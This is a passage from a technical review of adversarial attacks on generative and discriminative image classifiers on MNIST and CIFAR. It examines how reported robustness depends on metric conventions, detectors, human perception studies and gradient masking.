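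The bottleneck may account for some of this. Li and colleagues found that DBX becomes more robust as its code gets shorter. Under PGD at 0.2, it classifies 3.0% of digits correctly with a code of 128 numbers and 36.6% with 16, about the same as GBY with its usual 64. At 0.3, DBX with a 16-number code gets 16.0% under the worst of the three attacks, above GBZ (8.9%) and GBY (3.5%) with codes of the same length, though the generative models kept their lead at 0.1. A short code evidently helps a good deal by itself, perhaps because an attack has fewer directions in which to push it.

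Generative classifiers have a much clearer advantage on the two-class photographs. At 0.05, their accuracy under the worst of the three attacks is between 56.5% and 71.5%, compared with 18.7% for BNN and at most 4.2% for the other three discriminative models. At 0.1, GBZ keeps 40.4% and the other three generative models about 15%, while no discriminative model keeps more than 1%. The advantage is larger here than on digits, which suggests that it doesn't come only from a quirk of digits, such as nearly binary pixels. However, there are only two classes, the generative models are less accurate on unaltered images, and all of these figures are upper bounds.

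### A mean that depends on a convention

The paper also reports a mean minimum perturbation for each classifier under the fixed-budget attacks. Li and colleagues derive it from the grid of five perturbation sizes, so it only approximates the smallest change an attack needs. If PGD first fools a classifier on a digit at 0.3, they record 0.3, although a change of 0.21 might have been enough. If no size works, they record the largest size plus 0.1, which is 0.6 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-binary.

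This convention matters most for the most resistant classifiers. One can estimate the means from the published accuracies by assuming that an attack that fools the classifier on an image at one perturbation size also does so at every larger size. For GBZ on CIFAR-binary under PGD, the mean is about 0.21. But PGD never fooled GBZ on 52.8% of the images, so roughly three quarters of that mean comes from the arbitrary value of 0.3 assigned to those images. The same calculation for the momentum attack gives a mean of 0.14.

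Counting failed attacks as 0.6, which is 0.1 above the largest size tested, can even change the ranking. Under the momentum attack on MNIST, DBX has the highest mean minimum perturbation, at 0.250 in the reconstruction compared with 0.239 for GFZ. The attack failed at every size on 17.2% of the digits for DBX but on only 1.2% for GFZ, so the extra 0.1 raises DBX's mean much more. If failures had counted as 0.5, GFZ would have ranked higher, at 0.238 compared with 0.232. The results at 0.5 are doubtful anyway, because 40 steps of 0.01 can't move a pixel more than 0.4 from its starting value, and DBX's accuracy is the same at 0.4 and 0.5.

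A median would avoid most of this, provided that the attacks succeed on at least half of the images.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Li and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa$ set to zero, 1,000 steps and five values of $c$ (0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1000), and they report the accuracy at each $c$ separately. On MNIST, the lowest accuracies over the five values were 20.8% for GFZ, 25.0% for GFY and 26.8% for GBY. These three generative models had a small lead over the best discriminative model, BNN, at 19.7%. The other discriminative models had between 2.6% and 10.9%. At $c=10$ the lead disappeared, as the same three generative models had accuracies between 28.6% and 32.7% and the discriminative model DBX had 30.2%. Only GBZ did much better, with a lowest accuracy of 66.6%.

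However, Li and colleagues display the altered digits for $c=10$ and observe that many of those that fooled a generative classifier lie between two classes. Many 4s look like 9s, and many 1s look like 7s or very thin 3s and 8s. They saw less ambiguity in the digits that fooled discriminative classifiers. They judged this by eye from a panel of images and did not test it on human subjects, but it agrees with the argument that an attack on a good density has to move towards the other class. It also makes the similar success rates less damaging to the generative classifiers, since misclassifying a digit halfway between 4 and 9 is not clearly a mistake.

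On CIFAR-binary at $c=10$, the generative models classified 76.5% to 88.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 26.3% to 38.5% for the discriminative models. Successful attacks on the generative models also needed much larger $L_2$ changes, which were visible to people. Li and colleagues concluded that the attack was "ineffective" against generative classifiers. That is too strong for three of the four, GFZ, GFY and GBY, because at $c=1000$ the attack fooled each of them on more than half of the images. GBZ still classified 69.8% correctly at $c=1000$, the largest value tested, but its accuracy had fallen with every increase in $c$.

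One also can't read the columns for a given $c$ as if they set the same task for every classifier. Recall that the attack minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f$, where $f$ is a difference between logits. Multiply all the logits of a classifier by a positive number $s$. With $\kappa=0$, every label stays the same, and so does the nearest adversarial example to every image, but $f$ becomes $s$ times as large. The objective is then

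$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot s f(x+\delta),$$

which is exactly what the attack would have minimised on the original classifier with $cs$ in place of $c$. Suppose two classifiers are identical except that one has logits a hundred times smaller. An attack on that one at $c=1000$ would do what an attack on the other does at $c=10$, and at equal $c$ it would look more robust.

The logits of these models differ in kind. In a generative classifier they are estimated log-densities, and their scale depends partly on how much Gaussian noise the modeller assumes in each pixel. Halving the assumed standard deviation quadruples the weight of the squared reconstruction error. In an ordinary network, training sets the scale of the logits. On CIFAR-binary, GFZ still classifies 43.4% of the images correctly at $c=1000$, and BNN 38.5% at $c=10$. We can't tell from these accuracies alone whether GFZ needs larger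 changes to the image or just has smaller logit differences. Comparing the distances at a fixed $c$ doesn't settle this either, because they are inflated when the effective $c$ is too large.

FGSM and PGD are less sensitive to scale because they use only the sign of the gradient, but very large gaps between logits can still weaken them. If the correct class leads by 200 nats, the softmax gives the other classes a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes too. Tramèr and colleagues found such logits in a different defence, where the largest was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. Just dividing the logits by a constant before the attack lowered that defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 24% to 18%.

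Carlini and Wagner's binary search for $c$ avoids the problem. Distances found this way are comparable across classifiers as long as the optimiser works, but there are signs that it did not always work here. With a perfect optimiser, raising $c$ could never make the attack succeed less often, because it puts more weight on producing an error. Yet on MNIST, BNN's accuracy rose from 19.7% at $c=100$ to 38.5% at $c=1000$, and five other classifiers show a similar rise. The learning rate also rose, from 0.01 for the three smaller values of $c$ to 0.03 at 100 and 0.1 at 1000, which may have made the optimisation less stable. Unlike the original, this version of the attack failed on some images at every value of $c$, even for discriminative classifiers.

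### Three detectors

A classifier that computes densities can also refuse to answer. Li and colleagues tested three rules for rejecting an input, each with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean training images:

- Marginal detection rejects an image whose total density $p(x)$ is too low.
- Logit detection rejects an image whose joint density with its *predicted* label, $p(x,y)$, is too low for that class. An image of a cat that the classifier calls a dog may be a perfectly probable image but an improbable dog.
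- Divergence detection compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average output for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. The usual measure is the KL divergence. This rule needs no density, so it also works on discriminative classifiers.

On MNIST the density-based rules caught most large attacks. Marginal detection caught between 84.4% and 98.0% of the PGD examples at 0.3 that fooled a generative classifier, and logit detection caught between 91.5% and 99.3%. At 0.1, logit detection caught only between 52.2% and 68.7%. Smaller changes are harder to detect but also fool the classifier less often, so an attack's overall success depends on both rates. For GFZ at 0.3, PGD fools the classifier on 92.3% of the digits and logit detection misses 5.2% of those, so about 5% get past both. At 0.2 the figures are 62.3% and 22.9%, and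 about 14% get past both. An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.3 can choose to stay within 0.2, so the true share at 0.3 must be at least 14%. PGD gives a lower figure at 0.3 because it uses the full amount allowed, which makes its examples easier to detect.

The Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST show the opposite pattern. At $c=10$, marginal detection caught no more than 21.2% of them on any generative model, as expected if many are plausible digits between two classes. Divergence detection caught more than 90%, presumably because the attack with $\kappa=0$ stops when the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities, which is unusual for the classifier. A larger $\kappa$ would remove this near-tie.

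On CIFAR-binary the densities were of little use. At 0.1, where PGD fools GFZ on 78.3% of the images and the changes are visible, logit detection caught 8.2% of the successful attacks on GFZ, hardly more than the 5% of clean images it rejects by design. For GBZ it caught 17.0%. Divergence detection caught around 40%, but it caught nearly 80% or more on every discriminative classifier except BNN. So these attacked photographs had ordinary densities under the models that mislabelled them, contrary to the off-manifold conjecture. Li and colleagues blame the models, since squared pixel error is a poor measure of how natural a photograph is. In the slides for their conference talk, they answer the title's question with "Yes (when you have a good generative model)".

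They also tried adding a term to the PGD loss that penalises detection by one of the detectors. On MNIST this reduced the detection rate but often raised the classifier's accuracy, and they concluded that the attack could not fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. However, about 15% of the digits fooled GBY and evaded its marginal detector with plain PGD at 0.2, compared with about 30% with the attack that allowed for the random codes and the detector. Against logit detection, the share rose only from 13% to 16%. On CIFAR-binary at 0.1, the corresponding attack on GBY and its logit detector reduced the classifier's accuracy to 29.2% and the detection rate to 1.8%.

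### A density over features instead of pixels

For the full CIFAR-10 task, Li and colleagues trained GBZ, GBY and DBX on features from a VGG16 network with 93.59% accuracy. They took the features from either the ninth convolutional layer (CONV9) or the first fully connected layer (FC1), which comes later in the network. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 88% and 94%.

Under PGD at 0.02, a little below the usual budget, plain VGG16 still classifies 0.6% of the images correctly. GBZ gets 38.3% right and GBY 26.6% when they model CONV9 features, but only 6.1% and 8.5% when they model FC1 features. The choice of layer hardly matters for DBX, which gets 3.0% or 1.7% right. By FC1, an attack on the image has passed through more of VGG16's discriminative processing, and the features probably retain less that a density could use to resist it. At 0.05, GBZ on CONV9 features falls to 24.2%, so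 it improves a lot on VGG16 but still gets most images wrong.

The detectors also worked better here than on pixels. With CONV9 features, logit detection caught over 95% of the successful PGD attacks at 0.05, though only about 20% at 0.01. Li and colleagues explained this by citing research which found that distances between the features of such networks agree well with human judgements of image similarity. The agreement is not perfect, and they warned that an attacker with access to the whole system might find an image whose pixels hardly differ from the original's but whose features resemble those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues later built an attack on this principle.

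## Can people see the changes, and do they look like another class?

When Li and colleagues looked at the images that had fooled their generative classifiers, many seemed to lie between two digits. That observation combines three claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that the change is large in some norm, which anyone can compute from the original and altered images. The second is that the change is perceptible, meaning that people can tell the image has been altered. The third is that the altered image is class-ambiguous, meaning that people hesitate between the old class and the new one.

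A large norm does not settle whether people can see a change or whether the changed image looks like another class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Even if each of those pixels went from fully off to fully on, the $L_2$ size of the change would be only about 4.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.16, so that the background is slightly grey and the ink slightly paler, gives the same $L_2$ size, but the image is still plainly a 3.

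The norm of a perturbation also doesn't determine whether people notice it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which ten people viewed images from four attacks on models that take both images and text. All four attacks had the same budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Each person saw 40 attacked images, ten from each attack. The experimenters told them that half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. People picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from each of two others.

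Most studies with human participants ask whether an image looks altered. *SCOOTER* (2025), for example, sets out a procedure in which people rate each image on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether images had been perturbed. The answers show whether people can see the changes, but not whether a picture of a cat has started to look like a dog.

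Class ambiguity is also easy to confuse with the near-tie at which a minimum-perturbation attack stops. The near-tie is between the model's scores for two classes, which doesn't mean the input looks ambiguous to a person. In the earlier two-coordinate example, it fell at a point that was improbable under both classes.

### Analysis by synthesis

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) makes the fullest case for class-ambiguous changes. It counts MNIST as solved only when a model reaches at least 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples start to look to people as if they could belong to either class. The paper's classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), labels a digit by trying to reproduce it. It has a separate variational autoencoder for each of the ten classes, trained only on digits of that class, and chooses the class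 whose autoencoder explains the image best.

Small changes to an image might mislead the encoder network that proposes its codes, so Schott and colleagues used the encoder only in training. To classify an image, ABS tries 8,000 random codes for each class, keeps the best one, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Write $G_c(z)$ for the image that the decoder for class $c$ produces from the code $z$, and $\sigma$ for the assumed noise in each pixel. Up to a constant that is the same for every class, the score is

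$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2}-\frac{\|G_c(z)-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The first term penalises unusual codes, and the second penalises a poor reconstruction. A code has only eight numbers, compared with 64 in the digit models of Li and colleagues, so each decoder can produce only a limited range of images. (Some of the robustness may come from this, since a shorter code also made one of Li and colleagues' discriminative models more robust.)

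ABS also changes the softmax, so that it no longer gives confident labels to images that are improbable under every class. It computes

$$p(y|x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\left(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\right)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale factor and $\eta$ a small positive number. When every exponential is tiny compared with $\eta$, all ten probabilities approach one tenth. This lowers the confidence but never changes which class comes first, so it does not protect the label against an attack that only needs an error. It does help against nonsense images. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and climbed the gradient towards 90% confidence in a chosen digit. A plain convolutional network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues both gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, and ABS did not.

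A second version, Binary ABS, rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. It also multiplies each class's score by a fitted number between 0.96 and 1.06 to improve accuracy. Both versions label 99.0% of unaltered test digits correctly.

### How large a change can ABS withstand?

The squared error in the score makes it possible to derive a lower bound on the smallest $L_2$ change that could fool ABS. Take an image $x$ of class $y$, and let $z^*$ be the best code for it under that class. Let $a=\|G_y(z^*)-x\|$ be the distance from the image to its own-class reconstruction. Now add a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. The classifier could keep the code $z^*$, and the distance would grow by at most $\varepsilon$, so the score of the correct class satisfies

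$$\ell_y(x+\delta)\ge-\frac{\|z^*\|^2}{2}-\frac{(a+\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a wrong class $c$, let $d_c$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that its decoder can produce. The perturbation shortens that distance by at most $\varepsilon$, and the penalty on the code cannot be less than zero. As long as $\varepsilon\le d_c$,

$$\ell_c(x+\delta)\le-\frac{(d_c-\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

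The label is safe while the first bound exceeds the second, that is, while $(d_c-\varepsilon)^2>(a+\varepsilon)^2+\sigma^2\|z^*\|^2$. The $\varepsilon^2$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\varepsilon<\frac{d_c-a}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2\|z^*\|^2}{2(d_c+a)}.$$

The guaranteed distance is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all wrong classes, or zero if that is negative. (The closed formula printed in the paper differs from this one and does not follow from the paper's own inequalities, probably because of typing errors.)

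Apart from the small correction for the code, the guarantee is half the difference between the two reconstruction errors. If the best reconstruction as a 4 is at distance 2 from the image and the best as a 9 is at distance 4, no change smaller than about 1 can turn the label from 4 to 9. The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that a single perturbation moves the image directly away from the 4 and directly towards the 9. If each class had only that one reconstruction, and the directions to them from the image were at right angles, the boundary would be 1.34 away.

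Schott and colleagues report a mean guaranteed distance of 0.690 over the MNIST test set for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. They compare these figures with 0.48 for an earlier method with provable guarantees. The guarantee for ABS and Binary ABS assumes that the search has found the nearest image each wrong class can produce. If it misses a closer one, the estimate of $d_c$ is too large and so is the guaranteed distance. Repeating the search with different random seeds changed the mean by only about 0.005, which suggests that the search is consistent but can't prove that it always finds the nearest image.

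A change of 0.690 is also small, less than switching a single pixel from black to white. The guarantee therefore still allows many invisible changes that could fool the classifier, and only the attacks can provide evidence that there are none.

### How large a change did the attacks need?

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Because ABS finds its codes by search, it has no ordinary gradient, so they estimated one numerically by changing each pixel slightly. They also used attacks that need no gradient, including the Boundary Attack, and transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on a substitute network and then scale it until the target model misclassifies the image. For $L_0$ they devised the Pointwise Attack, which adds salt-and-pepper noise until the predicted label changes, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the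 label stays wrong.

They also designed the Latent Descent attack for ABS in particular. At each step it finds the most likely wrong class, takes that class's reconstruction $\tilde{x}$ of the current image, and moves the image 1% of the way towards it:

$$x_{t+1}=0.99\,x_t+0.01\,\tilde{x}.$$

When the label changes, one binary search finds the point of change more precisely. Another searches between the altered image and the original to make the alteration as small as possible.

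The table gives the median adversarial distance over all attacks in each norm, followed by the accuracy within a fixed budget. A digit that the model already mislabels counts as distance 0, and a failed attack counts as infinity. Unlike the means in Li and colleagues' paper, these medians do not depend on an arbitrary value assigned to failed attacks.

| Classifier | $L_2$: median / accuracy at 1.5 | $L_\infty$: median / accuracy at 0.3 | $L_0$: median / accuracy at 12 pixels |
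|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Plain network with rounded pixels | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |

ABS has the largest median perturbation in $L_2$, at 2.3, about twice the plain network's 1.1. The size below which attacks on ABS provably fail is much smaller, averaging 0.690. A mean and a median don't strictly bracket a single quantity, but the gap between what attacks have achieved and what the proof excludes is clearly wide. Because the guarantee is even below the plain network's median, it can't establish by itself that ABS is the more robust of the two. That ranking depends on how good the attacks on ABS were.

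On Mądry and colleagues' network, the Boundary Attack alone brought the median $L_2$ distance down to 1.4, while no other attack in the set got below 1.9. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5. On ABS, the strongest single attack was DeepFool with estimated gradients, which repeatedly steps to the boundary of a linear approximation of the classifier. Its median was 2.4, compared with 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.7 for Latent Descent, the attack designed for ABS.

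### A threshold that decides the ranking

Under $L_\infty$ attacks at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, ABS keeps only 8% accuracy, Binary ABS keeps 77%, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network does best with 88%. But Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

The medians show why. Mądry and colleagues' network was trained only on perturbations of up to 0.3, so its accuracy falls from 88% at 0.3 to 50% at 0.34. Binary ABS has a lower accuracy of 77% at 0.3, but does not fall to 50% until 0.44. Since accuracy under attack can only fall as the budget grows, Binary ABS is ahead at every budget between 0.34 and 0.44. A single robust accuracy at 0.3 measures the adversarially trained network just before its accuracy drops sharply.

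Rounding accounts for much of the $L_\infty$ result. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, so rounding at 0.5 undoes most changes smaller than that. Training and running the plain network on rounded pixels raises its accuracy at 0.3 from 0% to 64%, without a generative model. In $L_2$, rounding makes ABS easier to attack, reducing the median perturbation from 2.3 to 1.3, because an attacker only has to move a pixel halfway to switch it completely.

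Without rounding, ABS is vulnerable in $L_\infty$ because its score depends on the total squared error. A change of 0.23 at every pixel has an $L_2$ size of 6.4, nearly three times the median $L_2$ distance for ABS.

### What the altered digits look like

Schott and colleagues show the smallest $L_2$ adversarial examples for randomly chosen digits from each class. For the plain networks, the changes are almost imperceptible. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the changes are clearly visible, but the marks do not suggest any other digit. For ABS and Binary ABS, many of the altered digits look like something between the original class and the new one.

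The median $L_2$ distances are similar, at 1.1 for the plain network, 1.3 for Binary ABS and 1.4 for Mądry and colleagues' network, but the changes look very different. They are nearly invisible for the plain network, resemble digit strokes for Binary ABS and are meaningless marks for Mądry and colleagues' network. The direction of a change seems to matter more here than its length, and these results suggest that the generative model makes an attack take a different direction.

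There are two reasons for caution. Schott and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, as Li and colleagues had done, knowing which classifier each picture had fooled. The pictures also mix results from all the attacks. One of these, Latent Descent, moves an image towards a reconstruction from another class, so its results would tend to resemble that class whichever classifier they were meant to fool. Latent Descent was not the strongest attack overall, and the general-purpose attacks must have supplied many of the examples, but a fair comparison would show those examples separately.

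### Asking people

A better test would show people images from a model's decision boundary and record whether their answers split. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for discriminative networks in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They used a diffusion model to keep the images digit-like, and steered it towards images to which one network gave two digits about equal probability, or which two networks classified differently. After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, choosing a digit from 0 to 9 each time.

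For roughly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. That figure overstates the ambiguity, because it includes images on which nearly everyone chose the same digit. More importantly, a network's uncertainty was a poor guide to people's. For one VGG network, the rank correlation between the two across images was only 0.08. All these images came from near some network's boundary, which limits how high that correlation could be, but it was clearly low even so. It rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the network on people's answers.

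Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, included ABS in an experiment with people. A controversial stimulus is an image that two models classify differently and confidently. To make one, they started from random noise and changed it by gradient ascent until model A detected, say, a 7 and no 3 while model B detected a 3 and no 7. With $p_A(7)$ for the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7, the quantity to maximise is

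$$\min\{p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\}.$$

Each class has its own yes-or-no probability, so a model can also report no digit or several. Since the models' answers contradict each other, at least one model must be wrong, and people's answers show which. Ordinary adversarial examples, by contrast, require the assumption that the true class has stayed the same.

The digit experiment compared nine models. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present in 720 controversial images and 100 natural ones. Golan and colleagues then correlated each person's ratings with each model's. ABS predicted people's ratings best, followed by a simple generative classifier that estimates densities from distances to the training images, a capsule network variant that classifies by reconstruction, and a network adversarially trained in $L_2$. The other discriminative models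 did significantly worse.

The images show why. When an image was optimised to make two discriminative models disagree, it was usually meaningless to people, although both models confidently detected a digit in it. When one of the two models was ABS, the image almost always showed a recognisable digit, and it was the one ABS had detected. So to make ABS classify an image as a 7, the optimisation more or less had to draw a 7. People's judgements confirmed what the argument for visible changes predicts.

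Golan and colleagues also checked other explanations for the advantage of ABS. ABS has a separate network for each class, but giving a discriminative model the same structure did not make it more like people. Features from a network trained on a large collection of photographs did not do better than ABS either. Most relevant here, ABS kept its advantage when the optimisation started from real test digits instead of noise.

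Still, these images were optimised to make models disagree confidently, whereas a minimum-perturbation attack stops where two classes are tied. The experiment therefore does not show that people disagree about digits on the ABS boundary. ABS also did not fully match people's judgements. A person's ratings agreed better with the average of other people's ratings than with any model, and on the natural digits alone ABS matched people less well than the discriminative models did.

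### When people change their answer and the classifier does not

An attack can also change the class that people assign to an image without changing the classifier's label. Tramèr and colleagues studied these invariance-based adversarial examples. A classifier can make such errors because its label can stay the same even when the image changes a lot.

Their automated attack does not use the classifier. For a given digit, it rotates and shifts training images of other classes and picks the closest result. The $L_0$ version groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and adds only some of the clusters to the digit, to find a small set of strokes that converts it into another. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the change.

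Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a label that differed from the original. The automated $L_0$ attack succeeded on 55% of the digits, changing a median of 25 pixels in those digits. The automated $L_\infty$ attack succeeded on 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. The handmade changes succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

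Tramèr and colleagues ran several classifiers on the digits that people labeled differently after the automated attack. The next table gives the percentage of these digits for which each classifier chose the same new label as people did.

| Change | Undefended network | ABS | Binary ABS | Adversarially trained, $L_\infty$ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 80 | 58 | 47 | 56 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.3 | 33 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
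| $L_\infty$, 0.4 | 51 | 18 | 8 | 16 |

The undefended network agreed with people more often than either generative classifier did in every row, though the samples are small (21 digits in the second row). On unmodified digits, all four models agreed with people 99% of the time.

Rounding offers a simple explanation for Binary ABS. People can easily see a stroke that darkens or lightens pixels by 0.4, but most of those pixels round to the same values as before, so the classifier receives almost exactly the original digit. The model's robustness comes from discarding information that people use. Plain ABS doesn't round its input, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. A decoder working from eight numbers may be unable to reproduce a faint or oddly placed stroke under any class. The stroke would then add a similar error to every class's score, but neither paper tests this.

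These results limit what one can conclude from the pictures of ABS adversarial examples. An attack searches for the nearest point where the classifier changes its label, and people also seem to hesitate at many of those points. But the invariance-based examples show that in other directions, people change their label while ABS's label stays the same. The classifier's boundary may therefore be close to the human one in the directions that attacks find and still be far from it elsewhere.

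Changes that alter a digit's true class also complicate the comparison at 0.35. Once a budget is large enough to allow them, a classifier that always keeps the original label makes errors that robust accuracy counts as successes. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Binary ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, but it disagreed with people on 92% of the successful invariance-based examples within that budget. At 0.3, a person with an image editor could change the class of about a quarter of the digits. Because some digits can change class at both 0.3 and 0.35, a difference of a few points in accuracy at either budget is weak evidence of which classifier is closer to human judgement.

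Even a proof of robustness does not avoid the problem. Another defence had a correct proof that its labels for 87% of test digits would stay the same under any $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.4, yet its labels matched people's on only 12% of the handmade digits within that limit.

A better distance measure could fix this if it always ranked images of the same class as closer than images of another, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a measure, one could label every new image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

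### Class-ambiguous changes to photographs

On CIFAR-10, attacks on discriminative classifiers can also produce changes that look like another class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked an adversarially trained discriminative network with AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, and it kept 74% accuracy. In a small study, they showed people the images that had fooled the network and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fitted their original label. If all the images that had not fooled the network still fitted their labels, about two in five of its apparent errors were on images that no longer did.

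*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives informal evidence of the same kind. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the attacker's target label for images altered by at most 8/255. But a short list makes agreement easier, and a lecture is not a controlled experiment. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that adversarial images fool people more often when the attacked network is robust. So when an attack produces images whose class is ambiguous to people, that is evidence that the classifier is robust in some human-like directions, whatever makes it robust.

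Results with controversial stimuli are similar. For CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues replaced ABS, which does not scale well to photographs, with JEM-20, a hybrid network trained both to classify images and to assign them likelihoods. In tests with 60 people, JEM-20 predicted human ratings best overall, but on the controversial images alone it was not significantly better than two adversarially trained discriminative networks. The simple density model that had done well on digits ranked last.

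A robust network can agree with people on some attacked images and still divide images into classes differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, none of them generative. They made 1,008 "controversial" images, each of which a pair of the classifiers assigned to different classes. They searched among images a pretrained generator can produce, so that people could recognise something in the results. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made with it, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 86% of the time.

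The average is about 50% by design, since every answer agrees with exactly one classifier of the pair. The experiment does show that none of the four classifiers stood out, whereas ABS had stood out on digits. A fairer measure of overall agreement comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

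## Is the classifier robust, or is the attack failing?

Any robust accuracy or adversarial distance measured for a generative classifier depends on how well the attack searched for small changes that fool it. Gradient masking can make that search fail without making the classifier safer, because the small adversarial changes still exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. This problem was common when the first deep generative classifiers appeared. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

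A gradient can be useless because it doesn't exist, is numerically wrong, changes at random, or vanishes or explodes in a very long computation. Generative classifiers can have any of these problems.

### How a generative classifier can lose its gradient

In deep Bayes classifiers the most obvious cause is randomness. They draw new codes for every image they score, so the gradient from one draw belongs to a slightly different function from the one that will later classify the altered image. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. If $f_r$ is the classifier's output with the random draw $r$,

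$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on MNIST, at a perturbation size of 0.2, with an attack that accounted for their random codes. GBY's accuracy was 35.9% under plain PGD but 22.0% under this attack. GBZ's accuracy dropped by even more, while DBX's dropped only from 18.3% to 17.0%, although DBX also draws random codes. Plain PGD had therefore overstated the robustness of these two generative classifiers, GBY and GBZ, much more than that of the discriminative DBX.

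ABS has a different obstacle, which is its search for the best code. Differentiating through the 50 steps of gradient descent in that search resembles differentiating through a very deep network, where gradients tend to vanish or explode. Schott and colleagues estimated the gradient numerically instead. In principle, though, the search doesn't have to block the gradient. If it has found the best code $z^*$ for class $c$, a tiny change to the code no longer affects the score, and only the direct effect of the pixels is left:

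$$\nabla_x\,\ell_c(x)=\frac{G_c(z^*)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

This gradient points from the image towards the reconstruction that ABS has already computed. Latent Descent, which moves an image 1% of the way towards a wrong class's reconstruction, is therefore a form of gradient ascent on that class's score, and it ignores the score of the correct class $y$. The gradient of the logit margin includes both:

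$$\nabla_x\left[\ell_c(x)-\ell_y(x)\right]=\frac{G_c(z_c^*)-G_y(z_y^*)}{\sigma^2}.$$

It points from the correct class's reconstruction towards the wrong class's. Latent Descent generally moves in this direction only if the correct class reproduces the digit perfectly, which may partly explain why it did worse than DeepFool with estimated gradients, even though it was designed for ABS. The formula also has limits, because the search may stop before reaching the best code, and the best code can change abruptly as the image changes.

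Binary ABS also rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. Moving a pixel from 0.20 to 0.21 doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a numerical estimate with small steps is usually zero too. As with purification, an attacker can replace the rounding with an approximation when computing the gradient, a method Athalye and colleagues introduced.

### A lead of 200 nats

Saturation happens in the softmax, and it can affect a classifier with no randomness and no search. Recall that for two classes the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the log-ratio multiplied by $p(y_2|x)$, the probability of the wrong class. Suppose the classes are two equally common round Gaussian clouds, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their centres are 2 apart. At the first centre, the correct class leads by

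$$\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2^2}{2\times 0.1^2}=200\text{ nats},\qquad e^{-200}\approx 1.4\times 10^{-87}.$$

32-bit arithmetic rounds such a small probability to zero because its smallest positive number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the cross-entropy gradient also vanishes.

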